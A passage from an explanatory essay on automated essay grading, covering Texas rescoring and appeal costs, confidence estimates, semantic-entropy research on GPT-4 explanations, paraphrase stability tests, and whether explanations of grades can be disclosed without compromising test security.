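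Sometimes the fresh marks will support a grade even though the explanation shows that it was based partly on something irrelevant. The markers might agree that an essay deserves a 3, while tests on the grader show that it gave the 3 partly because the essay was short. The 3 should stand because it is the right grade, but the exam board needs to check other short essays, since some of them may have got the wrong grade for the same reason.

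### Who gets a second look

An appeal system helps only those who use it. Texas districts pay $50 for each test they submit for review unless the score changes. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests in 2026, and 34 percent came back with higher scores. The rest would have cost the district about $168,000. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, seven students went from failing to passing their English tests after the 2025 reviews. The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that the school's mostly low-income parents would have risked $50 themselves.

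A system can instead pick out doubtful grades before anyone complains. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays on the reading tests when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). State law will require automatic rescoring of certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

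This is a sensible use of markers' time, because a small error near a boundary can decide whether a student passes. But it misses large errors in scores further away. A student who should have received 4 more points, like many of the Dallas third-graders, could score well below the boundary and get no automatic review.

The Texas engine also uses a separate statistical model, trained on past matches and mismatches, to estimate how likely its score is to match a human one. The tenth of answers with the lowest estimates go to a person. In 2024 the engine agreed less well with people on these answers, so the estimate is useful. Prompted language models have no such component, so researchers have tried to measure uncertainty from the explanations the models write.

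Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, had GPT-4 explain its assessment of the same short answer six times. GPT-4 then sorted the explanations into groups with the same meaning. The spread across the groups is called semantic entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

where *p*ⱼ is the share of explanations in group *j*. If all six mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If three complain about missing evidence, two about unclear writing and one about relevance, *H* is 1.01. Six different explanations give the maximum, 1.79.

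The idea is that human markers would probably disagree about an answer that produces many different explanations. On 2,750 school answers, entropy rose with human disagreement, averaging 0.42 when two markers' scores were close and 0.84 when they were far apart. But the correlation was only 0.17, so entropy accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. When an answer that the markers strongly disagreed about was compared with one that they didn't, the first had higher entropy about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Entropy was somewhat related to disagreement in biology and English (correlations of about 0.2) but not in science or English language arts.

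Iyer and colleagues suggest that even a small signal can help teachers decide what to look at first. That is fair if the alternative is choosing at random, but a small signal would be a poor reason to deny anyone a review. In one of their examples, GPT-4 gave the same explanation every time for an answer about stretching plastics, although the human markers disagreed. It also gave several explanations for an answer on which the markers agreed completely. Newer models may do better, but a grader can be consistent and still be wrong.

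Contrastive tests could provide another signal. A provider could lightly paraphrase each essay, grade it again, and send it to a person if the grade changed. This measures how stable the grade is rather than how much the explanations vary, and the explanations may not be faithful. It would take at least one extra run per essay, and someone would first need to check that unstable grades are wrong more often than stable ones.

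None of these signals can detect an error that the grader makes confidently every time, such as a fixed penalty for a dialect. Such an error would show up only in a random sample marked by people or in tests designed to detect it.

### Disclosure and test security

Providers have a serious reason to be careful with explanations. Candidates and test-preparation companies could use them to find tricks that raise grades, as they already do with scores from the Pearson Test of English.

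But if a true explanation lets candidates raise their marks without writing better, the marks partly measure something other than writing, and the grader has that fault whether or not anyone explains it. Secrecy also works unevenly, because candidates who can afford coaching may learn the tricks when others don't.

The harm an explanation does also depends on when the candidate gets it. Texas usually releases its essay questions after the test, and its contractor trains separate models for each question. So a trick that worked on last spring's question may not work on the next one, although the models all use general features such as spelling and sentence variety. The case for secrecy is stronger for tests that run all year with the same grader.

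Even a provider with reason to keep its grader secret could give an independent examiner access to the exact version that marked the essay. She could run her own tests and tell the candidate whether the grade had depended on anything outside the rubric, without publishing the edits that changed it. If the grade had depended on something else, people would mark the essay again, and the candidate could get a fair grade without learning how to fool the grader.
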